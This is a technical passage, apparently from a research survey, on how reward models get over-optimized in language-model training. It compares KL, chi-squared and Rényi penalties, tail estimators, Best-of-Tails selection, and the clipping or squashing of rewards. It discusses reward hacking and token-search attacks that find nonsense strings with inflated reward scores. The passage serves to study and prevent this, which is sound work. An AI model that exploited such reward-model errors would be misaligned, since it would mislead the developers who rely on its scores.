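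Taking the logarithm breaks the argument behind χPO's guarantee, because the error can grow like √C, while the logarithm grows more slowly than any power of C. It also does not make estimation much easier, since one still has to estimate E0[w²] first.

Dividing the chi-squared divergence of the 55% policy by the output length of 1,000 gives about 10, but the result still grows exponentially with length. It is more common to divide log w by length, which gives the log of the geometric mean of the token ratios. Li argues for this with an example in which each token's ratio is 1.1. The output's ratio is then 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100, so a fixed cutoff discards long answers and the model learns mostly from short ones. The geometric mean is 1.1 at both lengths.

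However, the geometric mean cannot replace w in the chi-squared formula. The *training inference mismatch* page in the documentation of swift, another training library, lists a "sequence-level" chi-squared divergence based on the geometric mean. For the 55% policy, this would be about −0.01, but a true divergence is never negative. If all outputs have the same length of at least two tokens, Jensen's inequality implies that this quantity is never positive, however far apart the policies are.

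*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that dividing by length also does not make clipping comparable across lengths. In the 55% example, log w has a standard deviation of about 1.0 over 100 tokens and 3.2 over 1,000. Dividing by length reduces these to 0.010 and 0.0032, so a fixed clipping range is much looser for the longer outputs.

Shen and colleagues instead keep the whole-output weight but sharply reduce its largest values. For outputs with above-average reward, they replace w with w² · exp(3(1 − w)), where w is now the ratio to the sampler. An output that has become twice as likely gets a weight of 0.2, and one that has become ten times as likely gets a weight near zero. Their method averaged 70.0% on four math benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.1% for GSPO, which uses the geometric mean. It also beat GSPO on two smaller models. These results are evidence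 against dividing by length when correcting for old samples, but the experiments did not test a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ignore moderate likelihood ratios and measure only the share of a target policy's outputs that are at least N times as likely under that policy as under the model being sampled. They call this share the coverage profile. With N at one million, it clearly separates the 55% policy from the two hacks. They prove that the coverage profile is at most KL/(log N − 1) when N is above e. For the 55% policy this bound is 39%, far above the actual 0.3%.

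In one graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew linearly with output length, while the coverage profile after training did not depend on length. This can happen because a few badly modeled outputs can dominate KL. If a model gives zero probability to an output that occurs once in 1,000 samples, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

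Still, a threshold does not remove the effect of length if the policy changes the distribution of every token. Over 10,000 tokens, a typical output of the 55% policy has a density ratio of about 5 × 10^21, so nearly all its outputs have ratios above any practical N. The E_M penalty, which applies only to ratios above M, has the same limitation. Sriraman and Block doubt that a good comparison policy would have bounded density ratios on long outputs, except when rewards are binary.

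The penalty can be capped when rewards are bounded. The softened ratio w/(1 + ηw), used when chi-squared training has a separate reward model, never exceeds 1/η. Huang and colleagues require η to be at most β/(8Rmax), so the cap on the penalty is at least 8Rmax. That is more than any policy could gain in reward, so very large ratios are still discouraged. But the cap doesn't help a policy that makes small, useful changes throughout a long output, because its penalty approaches the maximum as the output gets longer.

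## Choosing the divergence from the measured reward tail

Under a Pareto tail, a penalty of order p has a finite optimum only if the tail index a is above p/(p − 1). When errors are light-tailed, higher orders yield somewhat less true gain. A developer could therefore measure the tail first and choose the order to suit it.

### The Hill estimator

The usual tool for measuring a tail is the Hill estimator. One sorts a sample of positive values from largest to smallest, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ …, chooses a number K, and averages

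log(z_i / z_(K+1))

over the top K values. In a Pareto tail, the logarithm of the ratio between a value and any cutoff below it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so the average estimates 1/a. An estimate of 0.5 means a tail index of 2, where the chi-squared penalty fails. The standard error is about 1/√K times the estimate, or 10% at K = 100. A larger K reduces the noise but brings in ordinary values that don't follow the Pareto law.

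The estimate should be zero for a light tail, but it approaches zero slowly. With standard normal scores, it is about 0.21 for the top 5% and still 0.08 for the top 0.1%. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against K and check whether it levels off. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, but not the optimal policy.

### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, because their Hill estimate of about 0.20 fits both a Pareto tail of index 5 and the top few percent of a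 normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

A sample of 30,000 reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 30,000, which strong optimization can reach. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with a base of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and a proxy gain of only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, but its figures give 0.019.) KL regularization fails when scores are large relative to the outputs' negative log-probabilities, and this string's score was far too small for that. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

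TOMPA, a later attack described by Zhang and colleagues, searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical strings with abnormally high rewards. Whether a reward model looks light-tailed may therefore depend on how hard someone has searched for such strings.

Huang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced InferenceTimePessimism, plotted score distributions for a single GSM8K problem under four reward models but did not estimate a tail index. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring response was correct, so best-of-n would pick a correct response once n was large enough. The smaller reward models separated correct from incorrect responses less well.

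Open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. True reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it usually rose and then leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

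This is the closest published test of the tail predictions, but it used β = 1 throughout. The eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so unless the code rescales rewards, the same β is a much weaker penalty after the transformation. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is also at least as large as the KL divergence of the same policy. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty's form from that of its strength.

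### How tail estimates go wrong

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether tail estimates could distinguish four language models by the toxicity of their outputs. Zhou estimated a shape parameter that equals 1/a for a Pareto tail, zero for an exponential tail, and a negative number for many bounded distributions. With toxicity expressed as a probability, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. A value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

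Any change of scale that stretches high scores can change the tail in this way without changing the ranking. The scale that matters for choosing a penalty is the one on which the optimizer subtracts the penalty from the score.

Small samples also gave misleading estimates of the shape parameter. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise it by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.2 between two light-tailed distributions takes at least 393 values above the cutoff from each, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570. The result also depended on the cutoff. One pair of models seemed to differ at only one of five cutoffs.

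Zhou notes that the problem with probabilities doesn't affect Kwa and colleagues' result, because they measured unbounded scores. Zhou adds that they did not test how stable their estimates were across cutoffs in this way.

### From the score to the error

These measurements describe the score U, but the danger comes from the error X. If the true reward V is bounded, U and X have equally heavy upper tails. If V is unbounded, a heavy-tailed U may reflect real differences in value, as with a trader's profits, and a strict penalty would then suppress the best outputs. U could also be light-tailed when X is heavy-tailed, if an equally heavy-tailed V cancels the error, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual.

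Even a perfect estimate of the error's tail would not show how the error depends on V. In the best-of-n tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores predicted harm less accurately than chance.

### The Best-of-Tails algorithm

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless use the scores alone to choose a divergence for each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, selects among sampled outputs using a Tsallis divergence, which is the power divergence under another name. (Their main definition is p times as large, but their weights match the one used here.) The order p runs from 1, for KL, to 2, for chi-squared:

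1. Draw n outputs from π0 and divide their scores by the maximum possible score, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top K = √n scores and average log((1 − U_(K+1))/(1 − U_(i))), where U_(i) is the i-th highest score. Call the result κ.
3. Set p = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0), where κ0 is usually the median of κ over all prompts.
4. Give each output the weight (1 + (p − 1)U/β)^(1/(p − 1)), and pick one at random in proportion to these weights.

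Step 2 is a Hill estimate for 1/(1 − U), the reciprocal of the gap between a score and the maximum. At n = 1,024 it uses 32 scores, so its standard error is about 18% if the assumed model is right. That is more precise than Zhou's calculation would suggest, because the model allows only one kind of tail. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy when n is below 50.

Because κ0 is the median, about half of prompts get an order above 1.5, however heavy or light the tails are overall. The estimate also depends on the maximum. Suppose the (K+1)-th score is 8 and the top K scores are all 9. If the maximum is 10, κ is log 2, or 0.69. If the maximum is 20, κ is only 0.09, and the method moves toward KL.

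### A different meaning of "heavy tail"

In the model behind the algorithm, the probability that a score lies within u of the maximum of 1 is u^(1/κ). A larger κ means a heavier tail, with more outputs scoring close to the maximum. At κ = 9, the average score is 0.9 and 77% of outputs score above 0.9. At κ = 0.1, the average is 0.09 and only one output in ten billion scores above 0.9.

This is nearly the opposite of a Pareto tail, in which extreme scores are rare but far above the rest. Best-of-Tails deals only with negative shape parameters on Zhou's scale, and its heaviest tails have the most negative values.

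The algorithm can therefore choose the wrong penalty when scores have a Pareto tail. Suppose the tail has index 3 and starts at 1, and scores have a ceiling of 1,000. Among 1,024 outputs, the top 32 average about 4.8, or 0.0048 after rescaling, which makes κ about 0.002. Hsu and colleagues use κ0 = 0.1 in one experiment. With that value, p is 1.02 and the penalty is almost pure KL, even though KL handles this kind of tail worst.

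### The expansion behind the rule

To justify the rule, Hsu and colleagues use an upper bound on regret. Leaving out sampling error and terms that don't depend on the policy, it equals

ε · √E0[w²] − proxy gain,

where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under π0. They approximate this for extreme values of κ. When κ is small, the part that depends on p is −(3 − 2p)κ³/β², which is lowest for KL. When κ is large, it is

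(1/κ) · [ε/(4(β + p − 1)²) − (p − 1)/(2(β + p − 1))],

which is lowest for chi-squared, again apart from sampling error.

The small-κ formula includes the effect of p on the proxy gain but leaves out its effect on √E0[w²], which is of the same order in κ. With both included, the expression becomes

−(3 − 2p)(1 − ε/β)κ³/β².

KL therefore has the smaller bound only if β is larger than the proxy's error, ε. If ε exceeds β, chi-squared has the smaller bound, even for light tails.

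A bigger problem is that the large-κ formula replaces the weights with an approximation that works only when the gaps between scores are small compared with β. The next table compares the formula with exact values at κ = 10 and β = 0.01, using the weights in step 4.

| | KL, formula | KL, exact | Chi-squared, formula | Chi-squared, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
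| √E0[w²] | 251 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

When most outputs score near the maximum, moving probability to the best ones can't require large density ratios, so the exact value for KL is small. With the exact values, KL gives the smaller bound if ε is below about 0.21, and chi-squared does if ε is larger. So for both light and heavy tails, the better penalty depends on the size of the proxy's error, which the Hill estimate does not measure.

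### Results up to 1,024 samples

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and a chi-squared baseline on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH. They used four reward models and three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they drew subsets of up to 1,024 responses from a pool of 4,096, and they averaged results over ten trials. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended prompts, they used another reward model's scores as the true reward.

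The results are mainly curves. In many combinations, true reward under best-of-n and soft best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared baseline stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails often reached a higher true reward than the baseline without declining later. It beat every other method with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model on MATH, but only matched best-of-n with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model on MMLU. With Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model on GSM8K, it ended up close to the chi-squared baseline.

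The comparison includes orders 1 and 2 but no fixed order in between. Using an order of 1.5 for every prompt might have worked as well as choosing the order from the tail estimates, in which case the estimates would add nothing. Shuffling the estimates among prompts would test this.

### Why the chi-squared baseline saturates

Some leveling off of the average proxy score as n grows is normal, because for a fixed β, more samples only bring the selected outputs closer to the optimal policy. The score also leveled off in the original experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used the exact chi-squared solution. With a lower β, it settled at a higher level.

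The baseline in the Best-of-Tails paper lacks this control because it omits the threshold λ. In the main text, the baseline's weights are proportional to U/β, so normalizing them cancels β. The appendix uses 1 + U/β instead, which, as shown earlier, acts like a penalty whose strength never falls below the average score.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The table shows the average proxy score for the exact chi-squared weights, the appendix's version of the baseline, and Best-of-Tails at order 1.5.

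| β | Exact chi-squared | Baseline | Best-of-Tails, p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Best-of-1,024 would average about 0.82. The baseline can't exceed 0.52 at any β or n. Best-of-Tails at this order also lacks the threshold, so it saturates almost as early. Its advantage over the baseline could come simply from optimizing the proxy slightly harder.

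The paper's test of β fits this explanation. On GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM and n = 1,024, the baseline's performance stayed stable as β fell toward 0.001. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to linear weights being conservative, but exact chi-squared selection would have moved toward best-of-n. If their code follows the printed formulas, the missing threshold explains why lowering β did not raise the baseline above its early plateau. A fair comparison would restore the threshold at every order and tune β separately for each.

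## Whether a different divergence removes the overoptimization threshold or moves it

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the optimization strength at which overoptimization begins. In penalized training, the threshold is a value of β, and a chi-squared penalty can make that value much smaller. Whether the penalty can remove the threshold altogether depends on where the policy ends up as β goes to zero.

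### The shared endpoint

Suppose there are finitely many outputs. Let U\* be the highest proxy score and m the total reference probability of the outputs that have it. A policy that produces only these outputs, in their original proportions, has some divergence D\* from π0. The optimal policy does at least as well on the penalized objective, so

U\* − Eπ[U] ≤ βD\*.

Expected proxy reward therefore reaches its maximum as β goes to zero. Under forward KL, D\* is infinite, but the argument still works with a policy that leaves a tiny probability on the other outputs. If f is strictly convex, outputs with equal scores get equal weights, so all such penalties end at the same policy, π0 restricted to its top-scoring outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for Rényi limits, in which this policy is optimal once the limit reaches −log m.

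The choice of divergence therefore affects which policies the optimum passes through as β shrinks, but not the policy it approaches. In the earlier example with three outputs, that policy always produces the hack, so optimization must do harm under every penalty once β is small enough.

Overoptimization can occur even when the endpoint is no worse than π0. Suppose average true reward declines as the proxy score rises above some level. Once the chi-squared threshold λ passes that level, the policy produces only outputs in the declining range. Lowering β then shifts probability toward higher proxy scores, so expected true reward falls. Under KL, the derivative of expected true reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance of U and V under the current policy, which also becomes negative once nearly all the probability is in that range.

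If scores have no maximum, there is no final policy, but the outcome still depends mainly on the errors. As shown earlier, true gain returns to zero when the errors are independent and Pareto-distributed. When the errors are independent and normal and V is also normal, true gain keeps growing forever, so there is no threshold to move.

With a hard cap of K on w, optimization stops at the top 1/K of outputs however small β is. K then controls the strength of optimization, and raising it leads to the same endpoint.

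### No finite penalty works for every error

If f is finite for every w, its conjugate f\* grows faster than linearly. Setting w = K in the definition of the conjugate gives f\*(s) ≥ Ks − f(K) for every K, so f\*(s)/s goes to infinity as s does.

We can use this to construct an error that defeats the penalty. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, choose a score u_k ≥ k large enough that

f\*(u_k/k) ≥ 2^k · u_k,

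and give it probability 2^(−k)/u_k. The remaining probability goes to a score of zero. Each u_k adds 2^(−k) to the mean score, so the mean is 1. But for any shift c and strength β, (u_k − c)/β exceeds u_k/k once k is large enough. From then on, every u_k adds at least 1 to E0[f\*((U − c)/β)], which is therefore infinite. By the dual criterion, the objective has no maximum at any β. If V is bounded, the error X has a finite mean too and causes the failure.

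For chi-squared, u_k = 2k² · 2^k works. The tenth score is then 204,800, with a probability of about one in 210 million, so sampling a few thousand outputs could not rule out such a tail.

A sharper inequality could not make the penalty work. In *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, Agrawal and Horel (2020) used the conjugate to find the smallest f-divergence that can shift a mean by a given amount, and to determine when no positive lower bound exists. A tighter limit on the divergence doesn't help either. Kruse and colleagues proved, under mild conditions on f, that if some distribution with a heavier tail than the reference has a finite divergence from it, another with essentially the same tail behavior has an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

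The construction fails only if f becomes infinite at some finite w, which puts a hard cap on w. The conjugate of such an f grows only linearly, so a finite mean is enough.

### Some penalty works for any given error

The converse follows from de la Vallée Poussin's theorem. If a variable has a finite mean, then some convex function of it that grows faster than linearly also has a finite mean, and that function can serve as the conjugate of a penalty.

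To build one directly, let f(w) be zero up to w = 1, and let raising w from k to k + 1 cost t_k, where the prices t_k increase with k. For s ≥ 0, its conjugate is

f\*(s) = s + (s − t₁)₊ + (s − t₂)₊ + …

Since U has a finite mean, its average excess over t goes to zero as t grows. We can therefore choose each t_k so that E0[(U − t_k)₊] is at most 2^(−k), which makes E0[f\*(U)] finite. If each t_k is also at least twice the previous one, the same f works at every β.

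For a Pareto tail of index 1.5 starting at 1, the average excess over t is 2/√t, so the marginal penalties can be 16, 64, 256 and so on. At β = 1, an output must then score about four million above c to become 11 times as likely. A penalty that tolerates such a heavy tail imposes this requirement on excellent rare answers too.

One penalty can also cover several candidate errors. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Uniformly integrable set of random variables*, any finite set of variables with finite means is uniformly integrable, which is the condition for a single convex function to work for all of them, but an infinite set may not be. A developer who chooses a penalty is therefore making an assumption about the error tail, even if they never state it.

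### What moving the threshold gains

An overoptimization threshold does no harm if training never reaches it. Suppose half of the outputs are good and score 1, half are bad and score 0, and one in a million is a hack with a higher score. The table shows the β at which good outputs would make up 90% of all outputs if there were no hack, and the β at which the hack makes up 10%.

| Penalty | Good outputs reach 90% | Hack reaches 10%, if it scores 2 | Hack reaches 10%, if it scores 10 |
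|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.46 | 0.092 | 0.81 |
| Chi-squared | 0.63 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

If the hack scores 2, a developer who has lowered β until good outputs reach 90% can lower it about another fivefold under KL, and about 60,000-fold under chi-squared, before the hack takes over. If the hack scores 10, KL has no safe range, because the hack takes over before good outputs reach 90%. Each range starts where its penalty has achieved the same improvement, so chi-squared's advantage doesn't come from comparing the penalties at the same β.

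The chi-squared penalty also limits the harm from any single misjudged output, because its density ratio is at most 1 + (U − E0[U])/β. At β = 0.1, an output with a reference probability of one in a million that scores 50 points above average can reach a probability of at most 0.05%. The protection is weaker when misjudged outputs are common. If they make up 5% of reference outputs and score one point above average, their combined probability can reach 55%.

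A separate β also keeps the amount of computation from determining the strength of optimization. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson method draws one output plus a random number of additional outputs, with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. But raising μ increases both computation and the strength of optimization, as raising n does in best-of-n. Chi-squared selection and soft best-of-n set the two separately.

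Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalties under TOMPA, the token-search attack. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and scored the decoded text with a second reward model. The second model's score rose and then fell under KL, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. All runs used β = 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Rényi penalties removed the threshold or the runs just never reached it.

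### When the policy cannot do much worse than the reference

Huang and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on single-policy coverage also protects against doing much worse than π0. For an exact chi-squared optimum, we can calculate how much worse is possible. Let D = E0[(w − 1)²], the unhalved divergence. The proxy gain must be at least βD, since otherwise mixing the policy with π0 would improve the objective. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, errors account for at most √(Var(X) · D) of that gain. So

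true gain ≥ βD − √(Var(X) · D) ≥ −Var(X)/(4β).

This holds for any dependence between the error and V, and equality is possible when V = −X/2. In the earlier example where the reward model favored wrong outputs, the error variance was 3, so the loss at β = 2 can be at most 0.375. The actual loss was 0.25.

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and a loss of 0.05 is acceptable, β must be at least 0.05. More data lowers this minimum if it reduces the errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that every annotator shares. The guarantee also disappears as β goes to zero, which the shared endpoint implies.

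KL gives a similar guarantee when errors are light-tailed. The loss is then at most β log E0[exp((X − E0[X])/β)], which equals Var(X)/(2β) for normal errors. If the upper tail of the error is heavy, this bound is infinite, while the chi-squared bound remains finite as long as the variance is finite.

### Clipping the reward instead

Changing the proxy score can move the endpoint, which changing the penalty cannot do. Clipping replaces every score above some level c with c, which gives every penalty a finite optimum and makes all outputs that scored above c tie for the top score.

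In the earlier example with five outputs, D has a score of 3 and a reference probability of 9.9%, while E has a score of 10 and a reference probability of 0.1%. Clipping scores at 3 makes them tie, so as β goes to zero, the policy returns D 99% of the time and E 1%. Suppose D's true reward is 3. The table shows the expected true reward in this limit, depending on whether E's score is accurate.

| Method | E is worthless (V = 0) | E's score is accurate (V = 10) |
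|---|---|---|
| No clipping or cap | 0 | 10 |
| Clipping at 3 | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| Cap of 10 on w | 2.97 | 3.07 |

Clipping gains 2.97 if E is a hack and loses 6.93 if E is excellent. The cap has the same effect because D and E make up the top tenth of reference outputs. In general, the endpoint of clipping at c is the optimal policy under a cap of 1/P(U ≥ c), where P is probability under π0.

Clipping can also make the choice of penalty less important. For the earlier example with correct and wrong outputs and independent Pareto errors of index 3, the next table gives the highest true gain at any β and the gain as β goes to zero.

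| Clipping level | Outputs at or above it | Highest gain, KL | Highest gain, chi-squared | Gain as β goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 65% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | About 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Clipping the score at 0.5 removes the threshold, and the gain exceeds the 0.85 that chi-squared achieves without clipping. This level works because every correct output scores at least 0.5 and few wrong ones do. Clipping at −1 also removes the threshold but leaves too many wrong outputs tied with the correct ones. Clipping at 3 leaves a threshold but eliminates most of KL's disadvantage. Finding the best level requires knowing where average true reward stops rising with the score, and a developer who knew that could also choose a good β.

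Clipping and capping behave differently across prompts. If only one output in a million reaches c on a hard prompt, clipping allows a density ratio of a million, while a cap of 10 limits the ratio to 10. On an easy prompt where 90% of outputs reach c, clipping leaves almost nothing to optimize, while the cap allows selection of the top tenth of outputs.

### Squashing the reward, and the evidence

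A sigmoid also bounds the score but keeps the order of outputs, so it does not change the endpoint. It only makes the differences between high scores very small. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying such a function to the policy's average score instead of to each output's score. With a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy could then get nearly the maximum transformed reward with almost no KL divergence, and so almost no true gain.

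The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded, centered rewards with diminishing returns as one way to limit optimization. Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several versions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, after correction for length.

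| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Standardized by mean and standard deviation | 0.0 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 |
| Rescaled by minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference response's score | 70.8 |

The sigmoid greatly weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores. At this KL coefficient, the optimal density ratio for an output 10 points above the reference response is only 3.8 times the ratio for an output 5 points above the reference. With raw scores, it would be exp(1000) times as large.

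The clipping in this table probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed upper limit of 5 did reduce reward hacking.

Rescaling by minimum and maximum is linear, yet it did nearly as well as the sigmoid. For fixed limits, this rescaling is equivalent to multiplying β by the range of scores. In another test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Much of the benefit in the table may therefore come from a stronger penalty relative to the reward rather than the shape of the transformation.

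Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so the timing of early stopping matters less. It helped less with GRPO, which, unlike PPO, doesn't train a separate network to predict rewards. Some of the benefit with PPO therefore probably came from more stable training of that network. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither the raw nor the squashed reward led to a collapse.

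*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking* changes the training process instead of the divergence or the score. It penalizes large gradients to steer training toward flat regions, where the reward model tends to be more accurate, and it outperformed a KL penalty in several language-model experiments. The endpoint argument concerns exact optima, but this method influences which policy training finds, so the argument doesn't show whether the method removes the threshold.
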